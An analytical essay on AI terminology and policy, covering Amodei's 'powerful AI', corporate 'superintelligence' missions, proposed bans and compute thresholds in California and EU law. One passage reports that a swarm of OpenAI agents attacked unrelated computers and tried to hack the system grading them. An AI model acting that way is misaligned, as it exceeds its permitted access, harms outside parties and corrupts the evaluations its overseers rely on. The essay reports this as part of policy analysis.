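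Now that AI systems are close to what people call AGI, more precise terms are needed. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd recommends naming specific abilities where possible, such as automating AI research or doing most remote work at the cost of a skilled person. People can check each ability separately without first agreeing on what AGI means, just as Epoch's staff could tell that a research plan wasn't good enough.

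## Powerful AI: Dario Amodei's substitute for AGI

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes the term "AGI" and uses "powerful AI" instead. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what AI might do for health, poverty and peace in the five to ten years after powerful AI exists. Readers needed to know when those years would begin, so he defined powerful AI with a list of abilities.

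### The definition, property by property

Amodei expected powerful AI to resemble the language models of the time, but with these properties:

- Ability: it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, programming and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- Interfaces: it can use everything a person working remotely can use, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It does this work better than the most capable people in the world.
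- Autonomy: someone can give it a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it gets on with the job as a smart employee would, asking questions when necessary.
- Physical tools: it has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Copies: the computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it.
- Speed: each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though it may have to wait for experiments or slow software.
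- Cooperation: the copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

The ability standard covers only most fields, while the interface standard has no exceptions. A system that surpassed every laureate in chemistry but edited film less well than the best film editor could meet the ability standard and would still fail the interface standard.

The number of copies depends on the data centre as much as on the model. A small firm running the same model on a few hundred chips wouldn't have powerful AI, although the model would be just as clever. Speed was the easiest property to meet. Amodei noted that 2024 systems could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds.

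### Why he avoided "AGI"

In a footnote, Amodei called AGI an imprecise term that had gathered "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He thought people discussing radical futures too often bring up uploaded minds and space exploration, which makes others take them less seriously. He also disliked how AI leaders talk about life after AGI, like prophets leading their people to salvation.

Time reported in January 2025 that Amodei still preferred "powerful AI" because of AGI's associations with science fiction. That month he also dismissed AGI as a "marketing term", according to Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans"*.

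### What the "country of geniuses" adds

Amodei summed up his list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase emphasizes a population rather than a single mind. A million copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed could do as much thinking as 10 million to 100 million people, roughly the populations of Portugal and Vietnam respectively.

In the 2024 essay, Amodei described this population mainly as a scientific workforce. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thought such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. But he didn't expect powerful AI to transform the world in days, because cells grow at their own pace, some fields lack data and clinical trials take time.

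Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, repeats the definition and uses it for the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns". He asks readers to imagine advising a major state on national security in about 2027, when a country of 50 million people suddenly appears, all of them more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to think ten times as fast as anyone else. The adviser would want to know whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists could use its people as mercenaries and whether a dictator controlled it. Even a peaceful country might put everyone else out of work or destabilise the world with its inventions.

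Amodei thought a competent official would call this "country" perhaps the most serious national security threat in a century, and Fortune (2026) opened its report with that judgment. Quartz counted the "country" phrase 12 times in the essay and observed that Amodei treats concentrated ability as a strategic problem before a moral one. The image also fits his policy on China, since the "country" needs chips instead of land and he wants the United States to refuse to sell chips to the Chinese government.

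The comparison to a country is imperfect, as Amodei acknowledges, because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something quite alien. Copies of one model might also share the same blind spots. Unlike a real country, the datacenter has an owner who can cut off its electricity.

### A weaker definition for the White House

Anthropic (2025) also included a section on the meaning of "powerful AI" in a March 2025 submission to the White House, which was preparing a plan for AI. The company asked for government testing of powerful models, stricter export controls and 50 gigawatts of additional electricity for the AI industry by 2027.

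The definition in Anthropic's submission was easier to meet than Amodei's. It required the AI only to match Nobel Prize winners, and it omitted the requirements for copies, speed and cooperation, so a single system working at human speed could qualify. Anthropic kept the phrase "a country of geniuses", although the omitted requirements were what made the system resemble a country. Anthropic may have wanted a shorter list, but officials who read only the submission would have had a much lower threshold in mind than Amodei's.

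By August 2026, Anthropic's policy page defined powerful AI even more loosely, as smarter than Nobel Prize winners in "many" fields instead of most.

### Which properties do the models of late 2026 have?

| Property | Met? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | No | The models are superb at mathematics but worse than competent professionals at some ordinary work |
| Interfaces | Partly | They can use a computer, but not better than the most capable people |
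| Autonomy | Largely, in software | AI has translated a 500,000-line program in under two weeks |
| Physical tools | Partly | They can operate some equipment, if people connect it |
| Copies | Unclear | The number depends on the owner's chips |
| Speed | Yes, for reading and writing | This was roughly true in 2024 |
| Cooperation | Partly | Groups of agents work together, but not always on what people asked for |

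AI systems quickly became more autonomous. In January 2026, Amodei cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person about four hours, with a 50 percent success rate.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which AI agents cooperated, but in unwanted ways. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system that was grading the swarm. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

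Ability is the most important property the models lack. Their uneven abilities still mattered at the end of the year, although Amodei had suggested in his January essay that this unevenness might not ultimately matter because models were improving fairly uniformly.

*Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a short notice in an AGI journal, also treats the list as a checklist, and criticises it for leaving out robust generalisation, abstraction and models of the world. This doesn't seem a serious omission. A system may need these to surpass Nobel laureates in most fields, but a definition based on ability doesn't have to explain where the ability comes from.

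### Is powerful AI weaker than superintelligence?

A single copy of Amodei's powerful AI could fall short of superintelligence. Bostrom required a superintelligence to greatly outperform people in virtually all domains, whereas powerful AI only has to be smarter than a Nobel laureate, by any margin, in most fields.

All the copies together are much more formidable. Google DeepMind's bar for artificial superintelligence was at least 200,000 years of expert work in one year. In that time, a million copies at ten times human speed would do

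$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

years of work, or 50 times as much. They could waste 98 percent of their effort and still keep up. They might waste more than that on a problem that was hard to divide or needed slow experiments, and Google DeepMind also requires success on virtually all tasks. Still, a system that fitted Amodei's description might well be a superintelligence.

Arena Magazine remarked that others might use the term AGI, "or even" artificial superintelligence, for Amodei's powerful AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström uses the term superintelligence for what Anthropic is racing to build, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

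Amodei's definition of powerful AI is also far more demanding than most definitions of AGI. A forecast of "powerful AI by 2027" therefore refers to a system much more capable than the median skilled adult.

### A bland name for a radical forecast

The phrase "powerful AI" could also describe much weaker systems, such as a good spam filter. When an executive uses it to forecast millions of minds, each better than any living scientist, it can make that extraordinary forecast sound like an ordinary product plan. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz made a related complaint about tone, that Amodei was trying to look like a sensible middle ground in a situation that wasn't balanced.

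Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, criticised Anthropic for trying to sound as normal as possible in its stock market filing and playing down the danger. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the filing also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which few companies do.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry critically, objects that "geniuses in a data center" is too grand and considers the image part of a mythology of AGI. Both complaints have some merit, since Amodei uses a dull name and a grand image for the same thing.

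His best defence is that people can check a list. Writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt turned the definition into three tests. Powerful AI should be able to:

- carry out AI research without human help, at least about as fast as people do;
- do virtually all the remote research work at most individual companies or laboratories, in most scientific fields;
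- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would count Anthropic's forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He gave powerful AI about a 6 percent chance of arriving by early 2027. The list gave him a basis for his tests but wasn't precise enough to be a test itself, so he had to infer how much work the copies could automate. He also had to guess that Anthropic's "we expect" meant a probability of about 50 percent.

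### The dated predictions

| Date | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei's first essay | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or take much longer |
| January 2025 | Amodei, in an interview | AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything within three years |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's submission | Powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's online summary | Powerful AI is expected in late 2026 or early 2027 |
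| January 2026 | Amodei's second essay | It could be one to two years away, or considerably further |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's policy page | It is expected in the next few years |

The online summary is the firmest of these. In it, Anthropic attributed its expectation to Amodei's 2024 essay, but he had written only that powerful AI "could" come that early. As of early December 2026, no public model has all the properties on his list. Amodei gave an earliest date, so this doesn't refute his own forecast, but the period in the company's forecast ends in a few months.

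Amodei's more specific prediction, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by about September 2025, came true late and only in part. In work published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt judged that this hadn't happened by then and warned that lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. By January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that AI did 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, but this figure covered only one company.

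Greenblatt may have been too cautious as well. He expected AI to make research engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast by early 2027. METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, which probably required an even larger speed-up in engineering.

### The term in the essays on slowing down

In June 2026, Amodei still wrote about powerful AI and the country of geniuses in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. His autumn essays rely on other ideas. In September, he gave two reasons for slowing AI development: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the incident with OpenAI's agents. Neither reason depends on whether a system meets his definition of powerful AI.

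Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) mentions "powerful AI" in passing, but its proposals concern frontier AI and recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's first voluntary speed limit applies to any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", as Häggström quotes it. For 14 days after training such a model, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. This threshold suits a speed limit better than "powerful AI" would, because the limit has to apply before powerful AI exists.

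In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei guessed that AI would probably help build stronger AI, but that the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine. Two years later, he gave this effect as his first reason for slowing down.

### The verdict on the five cases

| Case | Amodei's definition | Anthropic's 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance system | No, it has one skill | No |
| Remote worker | No, it only matches the median employee | No, for the same reason |
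| Costly scientist | No, it is too slow and only equals the best | Closer, since speed and copies don't count |
| Researcher without goals | Possibly, if it surpasses the best scientists and its owner can run enough copies | Probably, if it matches the best scientists |
| Best public models of late 2026 | Not yet | Not yet, but nearer |

The remote worker does not fit Amodei's description of powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", because it is not a genius, however many copies are run. The costly scientist is a genius, but it costs too much to run in large numbers. The researcher's lack of goals does not disqualify it, because Amodei only requires the system to carry out tasks that people give it, and he allows for geniuses who are completely obedient.

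The imaginary surveillance system is an awkward case for a definition that marks where the danger to civilisation begins. In January 2026, Amodei warned that a powerful AI could read billions of conversations, detect disloyalty as it formed and help a government stamp it out, and this system does almost exactly that with a single skill.

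## Superintelligence as a company mission and as a thing to ban

Amodei replaced "AGI" with the plainer "powerful AI", but several of his competitors adopted the grander "superintelligence" and announced that they were building it. Until then, the word had been used mostly by philosophers and people worried about human extinction. By late 2025, companies were hiring people to build superintelligence, and campaigners were collecting signatures to ban it.

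### OpenAI's warnings in 2023

Two months after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which its leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever describe superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". This gave readers little to go on because, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* remarked, they left AGI undefined. The closest they came to a description was a forecast that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Bostrom's definition is much more demanding, since it requires a superintelligence to greatly outperform people in virtually all domains.

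The three men thought superintelligence needed rules of its own. They suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast AI's capabilities grew each year. They expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. They would let companies go on building weaker models without licences or audits. They gave two reasons for building superintelligence at all. It would bring benefits, and stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work.

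In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than humans. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. It warned that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade and might cause human extinction. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that it had chosen the word "superintelligence" over "AGI" to "stress a much higher capability level."

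### From safety problem to mission

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company broke up their team. On 19 June, Sutskever launched Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and the investor Daniel Gross, according to Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* (2024). In its founding statement, SSI announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence." It planned to improve capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, without the distraction of product cycles. The founders didn't say what a superintelligence is or how they would know they had built one.

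Altman moved towards the word more gradually. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Three thousand days from then is December 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was starting to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", without explaining what the true sense was (Altman, 2025). That June, his essay *The Gentle Singularity* called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. It didn't define superintelligence either, and it made the idea less clear by saying that ChatGPT was in some sense already more powerful than any human who had ever lived.

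In the same month, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who became head of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the aim was to give everyone a superintelligence that helped them pursue their goals, have adventures and be a better friend, probably through glasses that could see and hear what they did. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, asked why the pitch felt so underwhelming. One reason may be that Zuckerberg described whom the system would serve but hardly mentioned how capable it would be, and a merely competent assistant could do most of what he listed.

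In November 2025 Microsoft introduced the term "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who ran Microsoft's AI division, used it to mean very advanced AI that always serves people. He expected it to focus on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and he ruled out an unlimited, highly autonomous system.

| Date | Company | What it meant by superintelligence | Compared with Bostrom's definition |
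|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | AI far more capable than AGI | Depends on what AGI means |
| June 2024 | SSI | No definition, except that it will be safe | Can't be compared |
| January and June 2025 | OpenAI | No definition | Can't be compared |
| July 2025 | Meta | An assistant for each person's own goals | Sets no level of ability |
| November 2025 | Microsoft | Advanced AI that serves people, often in one domain | Narrower, with a condition about control |

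Suleyman counts a system as "humanist superintelligence" only if it stays under control, so any system that fits the term is safe by definition. Microsoft could still build a highly capable system and lose control of it, though that system would then no longer count as humanist superintelligence.

Zuckerberg later used the word in a sense even further from Bostrom's. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* describes an August 2026 letter in which he imagined one person with a superintelligent lawyer and another with a cybersecurity superintelligence. A machine that excelled only at law would be narrow AI in Bostrom's terms, like a chess engine.

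### Why the companies changed the word

Altman said that AGI had come within reach, so OpenAI could look beyond it. His January essay fits this account, since the sentence about knowing how to build AGI comes shortly before the one about superintelligence. A month earlier, according to TIME, he had predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", with a long interval between AGI and superintelligence. But OpenAI had been writing about superintelligence since May 2023, when it wasn't claiming to know how to build AGI. His account can therefore explain why superintelligence became the goal in 2025, but not why OpenAI started using the word.

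"AGI" also had contractual consequences, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights once AGI existed. Altman clearly had this in mind in February 2025, when he added a footnote to another essay denying any intention to "alter or interpret" the definitions in that agreement. But he used "AGI" throughout the essay, beginning with its first sentence, and a month earlier he had claimed to know how to build it. It is therefore unlikely that he was avoiding the word for legal reasons. SSI and Meta had no such agreement.

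Microsoft's contract with OpenAI helps explain when the company announced its superintelligence team, but not why it chose that name. The old terms had kept Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently, and Suleyman announced the team nine days after the October 2025 terms removed that restriction. Microsoft could just as well have called it an AGI team.

Companies may have adopted "superintelligence" because so many were promising AGI that the promise no longer distinguished any of them. This seems more plausible than the idea that "AGI" was too vague. Altman did call it "a weakly defined term" in the February essay, and by August he didn't find it very useful, but most of the companies that adopted "superintelligence" never defined it at all. OpenAI also kept using the older term. In December, its *Ten years* (2025) still described the company as on "the path toward AGI".

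A company trying to hire people who were already working on AGI elsewhere had an obvious reason to promise something bigger. SSI's founding statement is largely a job advertisement, offering engineers the chance to do their "life's work", and OpenAI's Superalignment post ends with an appeal for applicants. Meta entered the competition for staff late. Altman complained in June 2025 that it was offering some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and Gross soon left SSI for Meta. Still, Brockman and Sutskever had recruited successfully with "AGI" in 2019, and the evidence doesn't show that researchers had stopped responding to the term.

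No single explanation fits all the companies. Altman's explanation seems to fit OpenAI's change of aim in January 2025 best, while recruitment seems to best explain Meta's choice of name. The simplest reading of OpenAI's 2023 footnote is that the company wanted a word for something beyond AGI.

### What changed besides the name

OpenAI's stated goals for superintelligence changed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 its leaders proposed inspections for anyone building it. In 2024 the company disbanded the team it had created to make superintelligence safe. In June 2025 Altman wanted developers to first align AI with people's wishes, and then make superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated".

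SSI changed the business model by proposing to sell nothing until its one product was ready. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reports that Meta raised the lower end of its forecast for 2026 capital spending from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October, mainly because of AI infrastructure.

Meta's policy on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, has shifted. Zuckerberg wrote in a 2025 letter that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) described this as a possible retreat from Meta's earlier openness. In a letter a year later, he promised to resume releasing "some open source models soon." Both letters used the name "superintelligence", so the name was a poor guide to what Meta would do.

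It was also a poor guide to what Meta sold. Zuckerberg wrote in 2026 that superintelligence's greatest contribution would be "invention, not automation". PPC Land, which covers the marketing industry, pointed out that Meta's automated advertising tools, which do work that media buyers used to do, were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year.

### A book and a petition

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. By superintelligence they mean a mind much better than any human at almost every task of prediction or of steering events towards a goal, except where there is little room to improve on humans. This is close to Bostrom's definition, and it doesn't include danger. In a separate argument, they say they expect such a mind to kill everyone on Earth if anyone builds it with methods like today's.

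OpenAI had also named extinction as a possible result two years earlier, but its leaders and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about whether anyone can prevent superintelligence. OpenAI's leaders thought that would take global surveillance. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to monitor the specialised chips that AI developers need, which are easier to find than people's ideas. They don't claim to know how many chips it would take to build a superintelligence, so they suggest setting the limit very low, at about eight of the best chips of 2024. Anyone with more would have to accept international monitoring.

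The Statement on Superintelligence followed on 22 October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Aguirre leads. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A data centre bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both conditions.

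The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and as the declared goal of leading AI companies. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

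The same data centre bill quotes the institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4." Everyone could identify that starting point, whereas the 2025 statement covers a kind of system that nobody had built. The statement also sets no date for lifting the ban. It would restrict companies less in the short run, because they could train far better models than GPT-4 without breaking the ban. This may partly explain why such different people signed it.

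### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a legal ban in 2026. Walker (2026) reported their plan on 3 September in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, and they released the bill three weeks later. It would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the 2025 statement would allow the ban to be lifted. The bill would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

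In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence in two ways, and either is enough:

- AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level.
- AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

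The first is an ability definition, but "match" puts it at the level that most people call AGI. Two press reports, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), instead describe the ban as covering AI that *exceeds* human cognition. The second is a hazard definition, and a system could meet it without being good at much else.

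Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A few AI company employees supported the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games." The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

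### Wang's warning and Sanders's speech

On 22 November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". He expected AI to be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement or of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

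That was an odd thing for the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs to say. One possible explanation is that Meta uses the same word for two things. The personal superintelligence that Zuckerberg promises is a helpful assistant, while Wang was describing something far beyond even Bostrom's definition. Wang's description is also hard to interpret, because there is no agreed scale on which a mind could be a thousand times smarter.

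Wang called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and argue only about how to build it safely, but he wasn't asking for a ban. When people reacted with alarm, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that Zuckerberg wanted most computing power to go to customers rather than to self-improving AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari went further and called for Congress to ban superintelligence, and the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings it would take.

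In a Senate speech on 1 December, Sanders quoted AI researchers and executives (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He called AI a "national emergency" and again asked for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (Giella, 2026; Mullick, 2026, *Bernie Sanders calls AI a national emergency, seeks development ban*). He admitted that he was no expert and that the fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry."

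### The case that a mission gives a ban its target

Supporters of a ban can argue from what the companies themselves have announced:

1. Several companies have publicly made superintelligence their goal.
2. Some of their leaders have also warned that people might not be able to control it.
3. Legislators may forbid people to pursue a goal that dangerous, even before anyone achieves it.
4. So a ban on superintelligence would apply to real projects, and the companies can't dismiss it as science fiction.

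This is a strong political argument because it puts the burden on executives to explain why the public should allow what they say they are doing. SSI would be the clearest target, since a ban would leave it with no lawful product.

A company's stated goal works less well as a guide to enforcement. A company can change its mission by editing a web page, and a law that depended on stated goals would give it a good reason to do so. Such a law would also miss companies that use other words, such as Anthropic, which calls its goal "powerful AI". It would, however, apply to Meta, which uses the word "superintelligence" for what amounts to a good assistant for everyone.

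### The objection that a ban needs a line

A prosecutor would therefore have to look at the systems, but couldn't tell from the word "superintelligence" which ones. If the test is whether a machine outperforms everyone at nearly everything, nobody can break the ban until they have built the machine it was supposed to prevent.

Sanders and Casar dealt with this by also banning "precursor" characteristics, meaning any that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six and would make it illegal to develop or possess an AI system with even one of them. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to deceive people.

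*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that this would ban AI that already exists. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list, so by the sponsors' own description, the leading companies would already be breaking the law. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

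The five test cases show how far apart the lines are.

| Case | The 2025 statement | The bill's definition | The bill's precursor list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance system | No, it has one skill | No, it can't plan or do anything else | Probably not |
| Remote worker | No, it only matches the median employee | Probably, since matching people is enough | Yes, AI research is one of the jobs it can do |
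| Costly scientist | No, it only equals the best | Arguably, if the sciences are a broad enough range | Yes, it could help design a weapon |
| Researcher without goals | Not as described | Arguably | Yes, it automates AI research |
| Best public models of late 2026 | No, their abilities are too uneven | Arguably | Yes, by the sponsors' account |

The remote worker is no better than an average employee at anything, but Sanders and Casar would probably still ban it as a superintelligence. They may well want this, since a million cheap copies could put many people out of work and speed up AI research. But someone who signed the 2025 statement hasn't necessarily agreed to such a ban.

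Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that the signatories of a petition can agree on what they want to prevent and leave the details to legislators. Laws often draw the line at something easier to check than the danger itself. Yudkowsky and Soares would count chips, and in 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested a threshold of capability or computing power.

The objection is right that the word "superintelligence" alone doesn't define where a legal limit should be. A workable limit must be well below superintelligence, so it will also prohibit or restrict some harmless systems. The size of the margin needed depends partly on how fast AI is progressing. If Congress left a margin equal to one year of progress and developers then doubled their pace, about the speedup METR estimated for Anthropic, the margin would last six months.

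Casar has since started looking for a narrower target. In November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and suggested that a "skinny bill" against it might win some Republican votes in the new Congress. A ban on an activity would spare legislators from defining superintelligence. But as Reason notes, the existing bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, and lawyers could argue about whether doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it. Engineers at the leading companies already use AI for much of their work on the next models, so a skinny bill would have to set a limit on that use.

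## Names in law: frontier AI, general-purpose AI and "Super Intelligence"

The main AI laws in California and the European Union regulate "frontier" and "general-purpose" models, and don't use AGI or superintelligence as legal categories. They single out the riskiest models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. In September 2026 the US government adopted the name "Super Intelligence" for all AI, however simple.

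Lawmakers seem to avoid the grander terms mainly because a company has to know whether a law applies to a model before releasing it, and preferably before training it. AGI is a poor test because people disagree about whether it has been reached. OpenAI's president believed his company had reached it, but ARC Prize, which had just given the company's new model a near-perfect score, declined to call the model AGI. Transformative AI is an even worse test because it is defined by effects that come after release.

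Developers know roughly how much training compute they will use, because they have to reserve the chips. Suppose each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about what a leading data-centre chip of 2023 could manage in practice. With 100,000 of them, reaching California's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{5} \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}$$

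The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ would take about three days. Nobody does either by accident.

### Frontier AI, from policy papers to California law

"Frontier AI" became a policy term in 2023. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues used it in *Frontier AI Regulation* for highly capable foundation models that might have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) To apply their definition, a regulator would have needed to assess both how capable a model was and how dangerous its abilities might be.

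At Britain's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed on a declaration that applied "frontier" to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The term also covered some narrow AI that could cause similar harm. It is unclear whether "today's" means November 2023 or the day the declaration is read. Many cheap models now meet the November 2023 standard. Under the second reading, a model can leave the frontier without changing, because a competitor has released a better one.

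California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, replaced the comparison with a number. As signed, it defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Developers must publish information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk.

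The law still defines catastrophic risk by hazard, limiting it to certain dangers, such as help with making weapons or a model escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident. Legislators used compute to decide which developers have to look for these dangers. This seems sensible, because developers can work out how much compute a model uses before they know whether it is dangerous.

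In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that used the same figure, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, and State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) credits their report as the basis for the 2025 law. In September 2026 he signed a law to certify independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks.

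### General-purpose AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers a wider group of models. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Although the name sounds like AGI, the definition doesn't mention human ability, so a model could qualify while being worse than a typical adult at everything it does.

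The European Commission's guidelines suggest a rough test: a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations and can produce language, or make images or video from text. Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft.

Legislators defined systemic risk partly by "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They told regulators to presume that any general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has such capabilities. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold,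 so the duty to notify can begin before training ends.

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, but it is less final. A model trained with just under $10^{26}$ operations is not a frontier model under California's law. The EU's threshold only determines who has to argue first. If a model is above it, the provider has to argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and if a model is below it, the Commission has to show that it does.

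### What a compute threshold misses

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. A model can therefore be among the best in the world without being a frontier model under California's definition.

A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that because Anthropic's disclosure says "most", its largest models could have used more than $10^{26}$ operations. If even one did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under the California law, though its duties for each new model wouldn't extend to the smaller ones. The EU's rules may well cover those smaller models, since a model below $10^{26}$ can be far above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. But Anthropic also said that many of its models used "considerably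 less", without saying how much less.

The gap will probably widen as training methods improve. Genewein and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer who needed $10^{26}$ operations for some level of ability in 2023 would need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^{3}} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{24}$$

for the same level in 2026, which is below both thresholds. A legislature that wanted to keep regulating that level of ability would have to lower the number every year. This would also bring in models that used as much computation as before but were weaker, perhaps because their developers were less skilled.

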